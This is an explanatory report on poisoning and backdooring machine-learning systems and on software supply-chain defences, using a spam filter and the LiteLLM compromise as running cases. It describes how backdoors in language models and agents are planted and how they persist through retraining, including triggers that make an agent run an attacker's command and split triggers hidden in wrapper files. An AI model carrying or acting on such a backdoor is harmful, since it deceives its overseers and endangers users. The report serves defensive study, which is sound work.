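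To check an approved extension, the provider could rescore some live messages on a separate machine with a clean runtime and compare the results. If 100 messages a day contained the attacker's phrase and the provider rechecked a random 1 per cent of all messages, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one on the first day. The check fails if the second machine installs its packages from the same compromised list, because both machines will then produce the same wrong scores.

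## Poisoned data that survives repeated retraining

Retraining a tampered model produces new weights, but it removes the attacker's changes only if the training data is clean and the run doesn't start from the old weights. Otherwise, those changes can remain after the attacker loses access to the company's machines.

How long poisoned data lasts depends partly on how it gets in. An attacker may add it once, to records that the company will eventually discard. An attacker who controls the program that collects the data can add more every day. And if a company trains a model on that model's own outputs, those outputs can poison the next training run.

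### Poison in a thirty-day window

Suppose the email provider retrains its spam filter from scratch each night on the last 30 days of customer reports, at 10,000 reports a day. One day, an attacker uses 300 accounts to mark messages containing an odd phrase as not spam. The 300 false reports make up 3 per cent of that day's data and 0.1 per cent of the 300,000 reports in the window. The nightly job trains on them in 30 runs. By the thirty-first, they have dropped out of the window, so the new model is trained without them.

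Suppose the attacker has copied the collector's storage key and falsifies 300 of each day's 10,000 reports. The poisoned share of the window rises by 0.1 percentage points a night until every day in the window contains false reports, and then it stays at 3 per cent. In general, if the window is W days long and the attacker poisons a fraction p of each day's data, the poisoned share after k days is p × k/W until k reaches W, and p after that.

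| Nightly run | Poison added on day 1 only | Poison added every day | Poison added daily until day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 31 | 0 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 45 | 0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 3.0% | 0 |

In the last column, the engineers replace the storage key at the end of day 30 but don't delete the false reports, so 29 more runs use some of them. Deleting the reports without replacing the key is worse, because the next run again contains 0.1 per cent false reports, and a month later the share is back at 3 per cent.

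Keeping more data doesn't solve the problem either. If the provider never discards a report, the 300 false ones are still in the data after a year, though they make up only about 0.008 per cent of it. Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

An attacker who keeps adding poison may visibly damage the model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes language models that continued training on text containing false claims. The models kept giving the false answers, but their writing eventually became repetitive and incoherent. A spam filter doesn't generate text, so the provider's engineers would not get this warning.

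### Timed edits before a scheduled snapshot

A predictable schedule helps an attacker who can change the data only briefly. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. Developers normally download a complete copy instead of collecting the live pages, and Wikipedia was then producing these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month.

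The programs took nearly a day to produce the English copy and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when the programs would reach a particular article. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but 32 per cent of the corrections in the study took more than an hour. A malicious edit made shortly before an article's turn could therefore get into the copy and stay there even after a volunteer had corrected the live page.

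Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles in this way. They made no edits themselves. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, so the practical figure is probably lower. However, it also assumes only one attempt per article, which lowers the estimate. Many smaller Wikipedias were easier to poison. Across the other languages studied, the median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

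The researchers told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and proposed two defences. It could copy the articles in random order, or hold each copy back long enough to apply trusted editors' corrections. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. The email provider could also wait a week before training on new reports, to give itself time to spot the 300 accounts. But the filter would learn about new kinds of spam a week late.

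Wikipedia has become a smaller target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put its share of documents in one modern training collection at 0.067 per cent. They studied public comments on ordinary websites instead. In a simulation using stored copies of real pages, 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment system, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

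### When a model's outputs become its training data

Customers report only a small fraction of their mail, so suppose the provider labels other messages with the filter's own verdicts. If a backdoored filter lets through a spam message containing the odd phrase, that message enters the next night's training data as genuine mail.

A simple equation describes what happens to the poisoned share of the data:

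x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here x(t) is the share in run t, and b is the share that the attacker adds from outside before each run. The number a measures how much poison the loop passes on. If a is 0.8, for example, 1 per cent of poison in tonight's data produces 0.8 per cent in tomorrow's. Applying the equation repeatedly gives x(t) = aᵗ·x(0) + b·(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), as long as a is not exactly 1. The result depends on a and b:

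- **It fades** if a is below 1 and the attacker adds nothing more. With a at 0.8, a share of 1 per cent falls to about 0.1 per cent after ten runs.
- **It settles** if a is below 1 and the attacker keeps adding poison. The share approaches b/(1 − a), so adding 0.1 per cent before each run leads to 0.5 per cent when a is 0.8.
- **It grows** if a is above 1, even without new poison. With a at 1.1, a share of 0.1 per cent becomes 1.7 per cent after 30 runs. If a is exactly 1, the share grows by b each time and stays constant when b is zero.

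In practice, *a* changes as the model changes, and no share can exceed 100 per cent, so the equation describes only the early part of any growth. It still shows what the provider can control, because *a* is the fraction of training data that comes from the model, multiplied by the ratio of poison in the model's outputs to poison in its training data. If the filter labels half the data and its outputs contain poison at the same rate as its training data, *a* is 0.5 and the poison halves every night. For the poison to grow, the rate in the filter's outputs would have to be more than twice the rate in its training data.

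Research on loops without an attacker supports this. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that repeated training on a model's own outputs stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and each run includes enough real data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that retraining on past outputs can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, and derives upper limits on the amplification for models that meet certain conditions. Wei and Zhang (2025) add an attacker in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. In their scenario, a company recruits malicious users to choose which of a rival's outputs go back into training, which pulls the rival's model away from what its real users want.

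Ordinary poison spreads poorly from one language model to the next. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, used poisoned models to generate training data and found poison in less than 0.1 per cent of it. A model poisoned to praise a politician, for example, does so only when somebody asks about that politician. The researchers analysed more than 4.3 million questions of the kind developers use to generate training data, and at most 0.24 per cent of each collection touched on the poisoned subjects. For ordinary poison, a in the equation is therefore close to zero. The researchers also designed poison that appears in answers to unrelated questions. This poison spread much better, and the attack worked about as well in the new models as in the original ones.

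The spam filter is more exposed than these results suggest. Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not choose the questions, but anyone can send email to the provider's customers. While the backdoor works, the attacker can send more messages containing the phrase, and the filter will label them as genuine. This keeps b above zero without a stolen key. The provider could prevent this by never using the filter's own verdicts as labels, or at least requiring some independent sign that a customer wanted the message.

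### Why old weights can keep a backdoor

These calculations describe the data, and also the model if every run starts from scratch. If a provider instead starts each run from the previous night's weights, its filter can be backdoored even when its data is clean.

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the current data. If no message in that data contains the odd phrase, training has no errors involving the phrase to correct. The backdoor may still weaken, because the weights behind it also serve other purposes and change as the filter learns about new spam. How quickly it weakens depends on which weights hold the backdoor.

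In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested whether backdoors survive further training, using small image classifiers that learned a series of tasks. Three established kinds of backdoor stopped working after two or three new tasks. The researchers then designed backdoors meant to survive. One uses the parts of the network that matter most for the first task, because these change little afterwards. In one test, such parts shifted by an average of 0.05 over the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for parts chosen at random. With 5 per cent of the first task's images poisoned, this backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time in most tests.

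These attacks needed more than poisoned data. One required control of the training process for a single task, and the other required altered training code that ran for every task. An attacker could get that access with a stolen platform identity, but not by submitting false spam reports. The early result is more relevant to attackers who can only add data, and it is fairly reassuring.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a language model reveal its hidden instructions. After the researchers trained the model on an unrelated task with clean data, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model scored 91.55 per cent on the new task, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had a backdoor, so the test score did not reveal the backdoor.

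Damage can also persist without an attacker. *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (2023) reports that an image generator produced badly distorted pictures after retraining on data in which only 3 per cent of the images were its own. Further training on real images alone did not fully repair the generator.

Training meant to make a model safer may not remove a backdoor either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger. The behaviour survived later training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. However, the team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the models directly on many malicious examples, which requires much more access than most outsiders have.

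### How much poison a language model needs

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. An outsider can more easily reach the pre-training text, so the poison has to survive post-training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison added during pre-training survives post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and poisoned 0.1 per cent of those tokens. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, another made it reveal the user's prompt, and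 a third made it favour a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make models obey harmful requests, did not survive post-training, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that small and large models could be backdoored with about the same number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model output gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, so measuring poisoned data as a percentage can make large training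 sets seem harder to attack than they are.

The same paper is less conclusive about persistence. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German, and then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain why. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

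Two studies from 2026 tested whether the effect of poisoned data survives further training, and their results differ. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1 per cent was poisoned to favour one company over a competitor. In the largest model, the poison raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points after pre-training but by only 2.6 after fine-tuning. The smallest model lost less of the effect, which fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

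Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data for agents that use a computer's command line, and kept all later training clean. The poisoned data was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With a trigger that can occur in normal use, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant, the rate in the largest model was 10.5 per cent.

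The two teams measured different things. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations gives a model many chances to unlearn a general bias, but few or none to unlearn a response to a trigger that never appears in them. That may explain part of the difference in their results, although the product bias in the 2024 study had no trigger either and partly survived. Wording the poison differently reduced the 92.7 per cent figure to 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues also counted a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so a user who makes one request faces a lower risk than the headline figure implies.

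In a single training run with the rare trigger and a much smaller dose (0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents), the agent still ran the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts and never did so without the trigger. This suggests that 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but not to attack an agent reliably. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has shown whether the upward trend continues in the largest ones.

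### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on two ways engineers might handle a suspect batch of data: training a small test model on that batch alone, or adding clean data to dilute it. The researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept 5,000 of its replies, which contained numbers and no German, and paired them with requests from a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples.

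The new model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar number lists, written for other users without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the 5,000 examples alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean ones raised the rate to at most 4 per cent.

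In the poisoned set, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data doesn't separate their links to German. The model links German mainly to the number task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. The clean examples seem to work by including the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1. With slightly different letters, it is

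L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(k + q·n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants c and k represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the name and to the task. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, c = 1,500 and k = 50, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples raises it to 0.76. If the extra data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 0.03.

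The experiments broadly agree. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. The effect also appeared outside language models. A small network that reads handwritten digits misread 9.8 per cent of marked digits after training on the poisoned set, and 60.5 per cent once the researchers added matching clean digits. In a test of more worrying behaviour, misaligned answers under a particular prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

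More clean data doesn't always help the attacker. At very low doses of poisoned data, adding still more clean data weakened the backdoor again, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor even with 100,000 clean ones. The researchers mostly used two small language models and a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may differ in large models or in full pre-training.

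A spam filter's window provides this kind of contrast because a day with false reports sits among days of genuine reports in the same format. Comparing a model trained on the whole window with one trained on the window minus the suspicious day is a better test than training on that day alone. This requires one extra training run for each suspicious day.

### Whether attackers have held a production loop

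None of these studies documents an attacker keeping a company's production model poisoned from one retraining to the next. Their evidence that poison can outlast retraining comes from models the researchers trained themselves. MITRE's "realized" grade for training data poisoning doesn't show that an attack's effects lasted through repeated retraining.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for a related attack, in which someone buys an expired domain that a dataset still links to and replaces the pictures. They found no malicious case, but the search is old and did not cover text or companies' private data.

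*Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers added a few harmless poisoned examples to its pre-training data and published the examples. They wanted to learn whether the resulting behaviour survives realistic post-training.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that attackers haven't done this. Unlike a mining program, a filter that lets one phrase through may cause only a few complaints about spam. The case would become public only if the company found the cause and decided to publish it.

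### What detection can find

Ordinary accuracy tests are the weakest check for poisoned data. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pre-training, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The email provider's nightly test can miss poisoning in the same way.

A fixed set of clean examples is better at catching broad changes than narrow ones. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of a system that continually updates its model of normal sensor readings. Small changes got through, but larger ones set off an alarm, either on the poisoned readings or on a clean sample kept for comparison. An attacker who wants the spam filter to pass all spam would face the same difficulty, but a backdoor limited to one phrase would not change the results on clean messages.

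Incoming data can be checked before training starts. The provider could look for new accounts that rescue similar messages, and limit how many reports any group of related accounts can contribute. For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. Hashes can show that a file has changed since someone first collected it, but not whether the original was already poisoned. Hash checks also reject harmless changes. When Carlini's team downloaded one image collection again, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

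The provider can also keep an old model running for comparison. If last month's filter would block a group of messages that tonight's filter accepts, an engineer can check what those messages have in common. This works on live mail, where the attacker has to use the phrase to benefit from it. The comparison fails if the old filter is already poisoned, and it produces false alarms when the new filter has correctly learned to accept messages the old one would block.

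### Rolling back data and weights

Rollback means returning to data and weights from before the attack. Suppose the false reports began on day 100 and the provider notices them on day 140. By then, all 30 days in the training window contain poison. If the provider has kept only the last 30 nights of weights, its oldest saved model dates from day 111 and is also poisoned. The last clean model is from day 99, so the provider would have needed to keep at least 42 nights of weights. Companies should decide how long to keep weights based on how long an attack might go unnoticed, not on the length of the training window.

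The old model is a temporary replacement, because it wasn't trained on the last 41 days of spam. If the provider can identify all the false reports, it can remove them and train a new model on the rest. Otherwise, it can discard every report since day 99 and train on older data, if it kept the reports that had left the window. Discarding all the recent reports is safer against the backdoor but makes the filter worse at catching current spam. In either case, training should start from scratch or from the weights of day 99.

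A feedback loop makes the clean-up larger because every label the filter produced since day 100 is suspect, including labels on messages the attacker never sent. If the provider recorded which model version assigned each label, it can remove only the suspect ones. Otherwise, it would have to discard all the automatic labels from the period.

Some shortcuts for removing a backdoor are unreliable. A company might train a replacement model to imitate the old one on clean inputs, hoping to copy its skills but not the backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that a specially designed backdoor could still pass to the new model, although not with every choice of inputs. Continuing to train on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but the results above range from rapid loss to almost none, so nobody can tell in advance how much training is needed.

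If engineers know the trigger, they can train the model to behave normally on examples that contain it. These examples give training an error to correct, which ordinary clean data doesn't. But engineers often won't know the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether training a model to ignore known triggers can also help remove unknown ones, and compares this with the forgetting that clean training alone produces.

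Starting again from clean data is quick enough to be the normal response for a small spam filter that trains in two hours, but for a large language model it can mean repeating all of pre-training. Developers of large language models therefore have a strong reason to save the weights at several points during training and record which data the model had seen by each one. They could then restart from the last point before the poisoned documents appeared.

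## What signing, provenance and pinning can stop

Many of the attacks described so far ended with a machine fetching a package, container image or model that its owner trusted. A company can check such a file before using it by verifying who signed it, looking up how the publisher built it, comparing it with a copy approved earlier, or waiting a few days to see whether anyone reports a problem. LiteLLM's October release is a hard test for the first two checks because its own pipeline signed the malware.

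### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes the file's hash and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against their own copy of the file. The check fails if even one byte has changed. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, but not who that person was or whether the file is safe.

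LiteLLM signed its container images this way before October. The release notes reposted as *pypi litellm 1.92.1* explain that every image was signed with the same stored key. They recommend taking the public key from one fixed commit in LiteLLM's repository, so that nobody can replace it. Checking signatures against that key would expose a fake image from someone without the private key. It did not help in October, when the pipeline that was supposed to use the key signed the attacker's images.

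Replacing a signing key is also awkward, because users need a way to tell the publisher's new key from an attacker's. LiteLLM replaced its key on 23 October but took another week to publish the new key's fingerprint and announce that GitHub now showed the commit containing the key as verified. A new key also doesn't cancel old signatures, so anyone who still trusted the old key after 23 October would have accepted a saved copy of the malicious images.

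### Keyless signing and Trusted Publishing

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets a workflow sign files without a stored key. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived identity token that names the workflow and its repository. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The workflow signs the file, deletes the key and records the signature in a public log. LiteLLM adopted this method in November, using Sigstore's tool Cosign, which reached version 3 in October 2025.

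A keyless signature proves which workflow signed the file. An attacker can get a certificate for their own workflow, so the user has to specify which workflow to accept. A program that checks only whether a valid Sigstore signature exists will accept a file signed by anyone.

Trusted Publishing uses the same kind of identity token to prove to PyPI that an upload request comes from the workflow the project registered. Anyone who later installs the package needs separate evidence, which PyPI calls an attestation. PyPI's *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, the page for an unrelated package called fast-litellm, includes an attestation that gives the file's name and hash, the workflow that published it and the repository that contains the workflow.

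Attestations became common because developers got them without extra work. According to Willison's *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub began creating them by default on 29 October 2024 for projects that used Trusted Publishing, about 20,000 packages at the time. In its review of 2025, PyPI reported that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, but only 17 per cent of that year's uploads had an attestation. A company that refused every package without one would therefore have to do without much of PyPI.

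### Provenance under SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing how a publisher made a file and how far to trust that description. A SLSA provenance record contains the file's hash, the build service, the instructions it followed and the inputs it used. The build track has three levels above zero. At level 1 the record exists, at level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps.

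Level 3 would make it much harder for a malicious build step to forge the record. It doesn't stop an attacker who changes the instructions before the build starts, because the service will follow the new instructions and record them accurately. SLSA version 1.2, from November 2025, added a source track for this problem. The track's highest level requires two people to review each change to the source code.

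SLSA provenance may also omit some of a build's inputs. Even level 3 requires only a best effort to list the files that the build downloads, although it requires a full record of the settings that someone outside the build can choose.

### Would a provenance rule have rejected the October release?

The October attacker changed LiteLLM's release workflow to fetch code from a lookalike repository. Cornelißen gives the lookalike's name as Berri-AI/litellm; the real one is BerriAI/litellm. A user might expect a rule requiring the correct repository to catch the extra hyphen.

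The malware in version 1.107.0 would almost certainly have passed a rule requiring LiteLLM's usual release workflow. A PyPI attestation identifies the repository that contains the workflow, and that repository was genuine, or PyPI would have rejected the upload. It remains unclear what the record for this version listed as its source, because LiteLLM had moved its release workflow into a separate repository after the March attack, so two repositories were involved.

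A SLSA record might have done no better. GitHub's standard tool for creating one records the repository and commit that started the workflow, but not code that a later step downloads. The record would have included the lookalike's name only if LiteLLM had set up its pipeline to record where it fetched the code. A rule requiring an exact name match would then have rejected the release, though a person skimming the record could easily have missed the hyphen.

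The same rule gives different results for other releases described earlier:

| Malicious release | How it reached the registry | Would a rule requiring the usual release workflow have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The real workflow, with a poisoned cache | No |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | An old PyPI token | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | A stolen npm token | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A stolen PyPI token | No, because LiteLLM did not yet publish through a workflow that users could require |
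| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | The real workflow, with the attacker's code | Almost certainly not |

The rule protects against stolen publishing tokens, but not against an attacker who gets the real workflow to publish. Users have to enforce it themselves, because PyPI and npm accepted the uploads made with stolen tokens even though the attestations were missing.

### Whether signing just certifies a hijacked pipeline

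The October attack can be used to argue against signing. Cornelißen observes that the signature and origin looked correct because the real pipeline had produced the release. The signature may even have made the release more dangerous, if it persuaded anyone to skip other checks. On this view, publishers have spent years securing the last step of a process that attackers can enter much earlier.

Signing rules out some routes for delivering malware and leaves the attacker with fewer, more complicated ones, but nobody should treat a signature as a judgement about the code. Signing only helps if the publisher also secures the remaining routes. Several protections are possible, and the October attack shows the weakness of the obvious ones.

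SLSA's highest source level requires two people to review each change. If a token is enough to approve a change, an attacker who holds several people's tokens can pose as several reviewers. Jensen and Wang report that in October one attacker held tokens from three people.

An approval is much stronger if it requires something that a token can't supply, such as a physical security key. LiteLLM's usual approval from a device in its office came close to this, but anyone with the owner's token could switch the requirement off. LiteLLM could avoid that by having the device produce a second signature and telling users to reject any release without both signatures. An attacker with the token could then change every setting on GitHub but couldn't create the second signature. The person holding the device would still have to check what they were signing, and someone who approves several releases a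 week may stop looking closely.

Users could also accept only releases built with a reviewed version of the release workflow. The attacker had to commit a change to that workflow, so a rule requiring the last reviewed commit would have rejected the release. Few users would want to update such a rule whenever LiteLLM edited its workflow, but a large customer could do it, as could a security company on behalf of many customers.

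### Comparing the package with its source

A more direct check is to ignore the signature and compare the package with the public code. When Singh did this for 1.107.0, the package didn't match the release's official tag. The tag pointed to a commit almost two hours older than the code in the package, and that commit's version number was already 1.108.0.

An automatic version of this check would have raised an alarm in October, but also for genuine releases such as 1.106.2, which contain some of the same small edits. LiteLLM would need to remove these differences, or at least publish a list of them, before users could treat a mismatch as a sign of an attack. The comparison should also cover the package that people install, because the source package did not include the malware folder and its only trace there was one line in the build settings.

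Rebuilding the package from the official source avoids the comparison, because the official tag was clean. Chainguard, which sells packages rebuilt this way, says in *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) that its customers would have been protected from the Ultralytics attack. That is plausible, because the malicious code entered during the build and was never in the public source. Rebuilding would not help if an attacker got malicious code into the source itself.

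### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files, with the weights in some and settings in others. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing such folders, two months after version 1.0 of the accompanying software came out. The software hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The publisher can sign with a stored key, a company certificate or Sigstore. If the signature and hashes pass verification, no file on the list has changed since the publisher signed the list.

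Signing would have stopped the simple model replacement in IBM's SageMaker test, as long as the tester couldn't also sign files and the deployment program refused unsigned ones. It would not stop poisoned spam reports, because the training job would produce a backdoored model and the provider would sign it.

A user who suspects ordinary software has been tampered with can rebuild it and compare the result with the copy they received. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that this rarely works for trained models, because training twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights. A hash can show that a model file is unchanged, but not that the training described in its provenance record produced it, so the user has to trust the service that made the record.

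Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA and in-toto, the format behind it, can't represent a model's ancestry, because one model may descend from several others made by different organisations. This seems too strong, since a SLSA record can list several inputs, but in practice every organisation in the chain would have to publish a record, and most don't. Chainguard found in early 2026 that only a few platforms, such as Nvidia's model catalogue, offered signed models, and that the common tools for building pipelines did not encourage signing.

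### Conjunctive poisoning and the files around the weights

Suppose the email provider downloads a language model to answer customers' questions. Besides the weights, it also downloads a wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper is a short program that puts each question into a template, sends it to the model and tidies up the answer. The configuration file contains the wrapper's settings, such as the maximum length of an answer. Engineers often edit both files, and many companies that check the weights don't check them.

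*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows how altering a model's wrapper and configuration files can change its answers while the weights stay the same. In the paper's scenario, a malicious developer alters both files in a genuine model and uploads the bundle to a site such as Hugging Face.

The altered wrapper contains an innocent-looking phrase, and the configuration file contains two codes that look like random characters. Each time the model answers, the wrapper combines the phrase with a secret key and compares the result with the first code. It then hashes its own text and compares the result with the second. If both match, the wrapper changes the answer, for example by adding a sentence at the start. Otherwise, the customer sees the model's real answer.

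The researchers compared this with simpler versions. Putting a readable condition in the configuration file worked but was easy to spot. Putting the whole trigger in the wrapper was also easy to spot. Splitting the trigger between the two files made it harder to detect with a scanner that examines one file at a time, because each file contains only half of the mechanism. They tested the attack on fifteen deployments of language models and models that also process images.

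The wrapper ignores spacing and comments when it hashes itself, so reformatting the file doesn't disable the attack, but changing the wrapper's logic does. An engineer who fixed an unrelated bug in the wrapper would therefore disable the attack without knowing it had been there.

The attack works only if somebody supplies the secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, for example in an environment variable, because the key isn't in the files. An outsider who has only uploaded a bundle can't normally do that. An engineer who read the wrapper's code closely should also wonder why it hashes itself. The experiment is better evidence of a gap in what companies verify than of a likely attack, since anyone who can change the wrapper also has simpler ways to change the answers.

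One signature over the whole bundle is needed to close the gap. OpenSSF's method allows this, because its list can include the wrapper and configuration alongside the weights. Signing each file separately is weaker, because an attacker could combine a genuine wrapper from one release with a genuine configuration from another. The user also has to require the original publisher's signature, because the malicious developer can sign the altered bundle, and a program that accepts any valid signature will load it.

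If the provider's engineers edit the template after downloading it, the publisher's signature no longer matches. They would need to check the original bundle before editing it, then sign the result with the company's own key. Arif and colleagues propose an additional check while the system runs, in which a small program verifies the wrapper and records what it did to each answer.

### Bills of materials

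A bill of materials lists everything in a product. For an AI system, it can include the model, the datasets, the software packages and their versions, and the licences. Two common formats support AI components, CycloneDX since version 1.5 in 2023 and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024.

Such a list is mainly useful after an attack. On 21 October, a company with an up-to-date list for every server could have found those running LiteLLM 1.107.0 with one search instead of inspecting each machine. The list doesn't prove that a component is safe, or that the list itself is complete.

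The lists can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies commonly use to build AI systems, and found that the projects together depend on 11,508 packages. An engineer who spent one minute on each package would need almost five 40-hour weeks. Lists of that size are useful mainly to software that searches them, because people can't review them by hand.

### Pinning

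Pinning fixes a dependency so that it can't change unnoticed, but its strength depends on what the engineer pins. A label such as "latest" is the weakest form and barely pins anything. A version number or tag is better, but an attacker who controls the repository can move a tag, as the Trivy attack showed. A cryptographic hash is the strongest form because it is computed from the contents, so if they change, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. LiteLLM's pipeline didn't check Trivy against a hash in March, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

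Engineers can pin Python packages by recording the version and hash of every dependency in a lockfile, and container images by using the digest, which is the image's hash, instead of a tag. A server that used a lockfile made before 21 October would not have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, however convincing its signature. Pinning worked here where provenance failed because it doesn't require anyone to judge the new release.

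A lockfile preserves whatever the engineer put in it. Someone who created one at noon UTC on 21 October could have pinned the malware, and every later installation from that lockfile would have tried to download the same malicious file. Once PyPI removed the file, installation would fail unless the company had its own cache of packages. Pinning also can't keep a model unchanged when another firm hosts it, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, the provider can change the model without the customer's agreement.

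Engineers eventually have to update the pins, and when they do, the company is as exposed to a malicious new release as if it had never pinned anything.

### Waiting before an upgrade

When updating, the company can use a waiting period, accepting a new version only after it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody else finds any malware first. Some installers, including uv for Python and pnpm for JavaScript, can enforce the wait automatically.

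Both LiteLLM attacks were over within hours. PyPI offered the malicious packages for about two and a half hours in March and an hour and three-quarters in October. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the longest estimate for March, about five and a half hours, which is close to the time between the first upload and the deletion of the files. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, GitHub's registry removed October's malicious container images at 13:51 UTC, after about two hours, and Docker Hub removed them half an hour later.

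If the email provider had reinstalled the newest LiteLLM from PyPI once a day at a random time, it would have had an 11 per cent chance of getting the malware in March, a 7 per cent chance in October, and a 17 per cent chance of getting it at least once. With an hourly job, it would have been infected both times, because the malware was available for more than an hour each time. Waiting a day before installing each new release would have eliminated the risk from these releases.

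Waiting seven days instead of one would have given the same result in these two attacks, so they offer no evidence for the longer wait. A one-day wait would also have avoided the first malicious Ultralytics release, which was available for about twelve hours, and Cline's, which was available for eight. Longer waits help when nobody is checking new releases, such as over a holiday weekend. Even seven days would not have been enough to avoid the XZ Utils backdoor, which was public for about five weeks before a developer noticed it.

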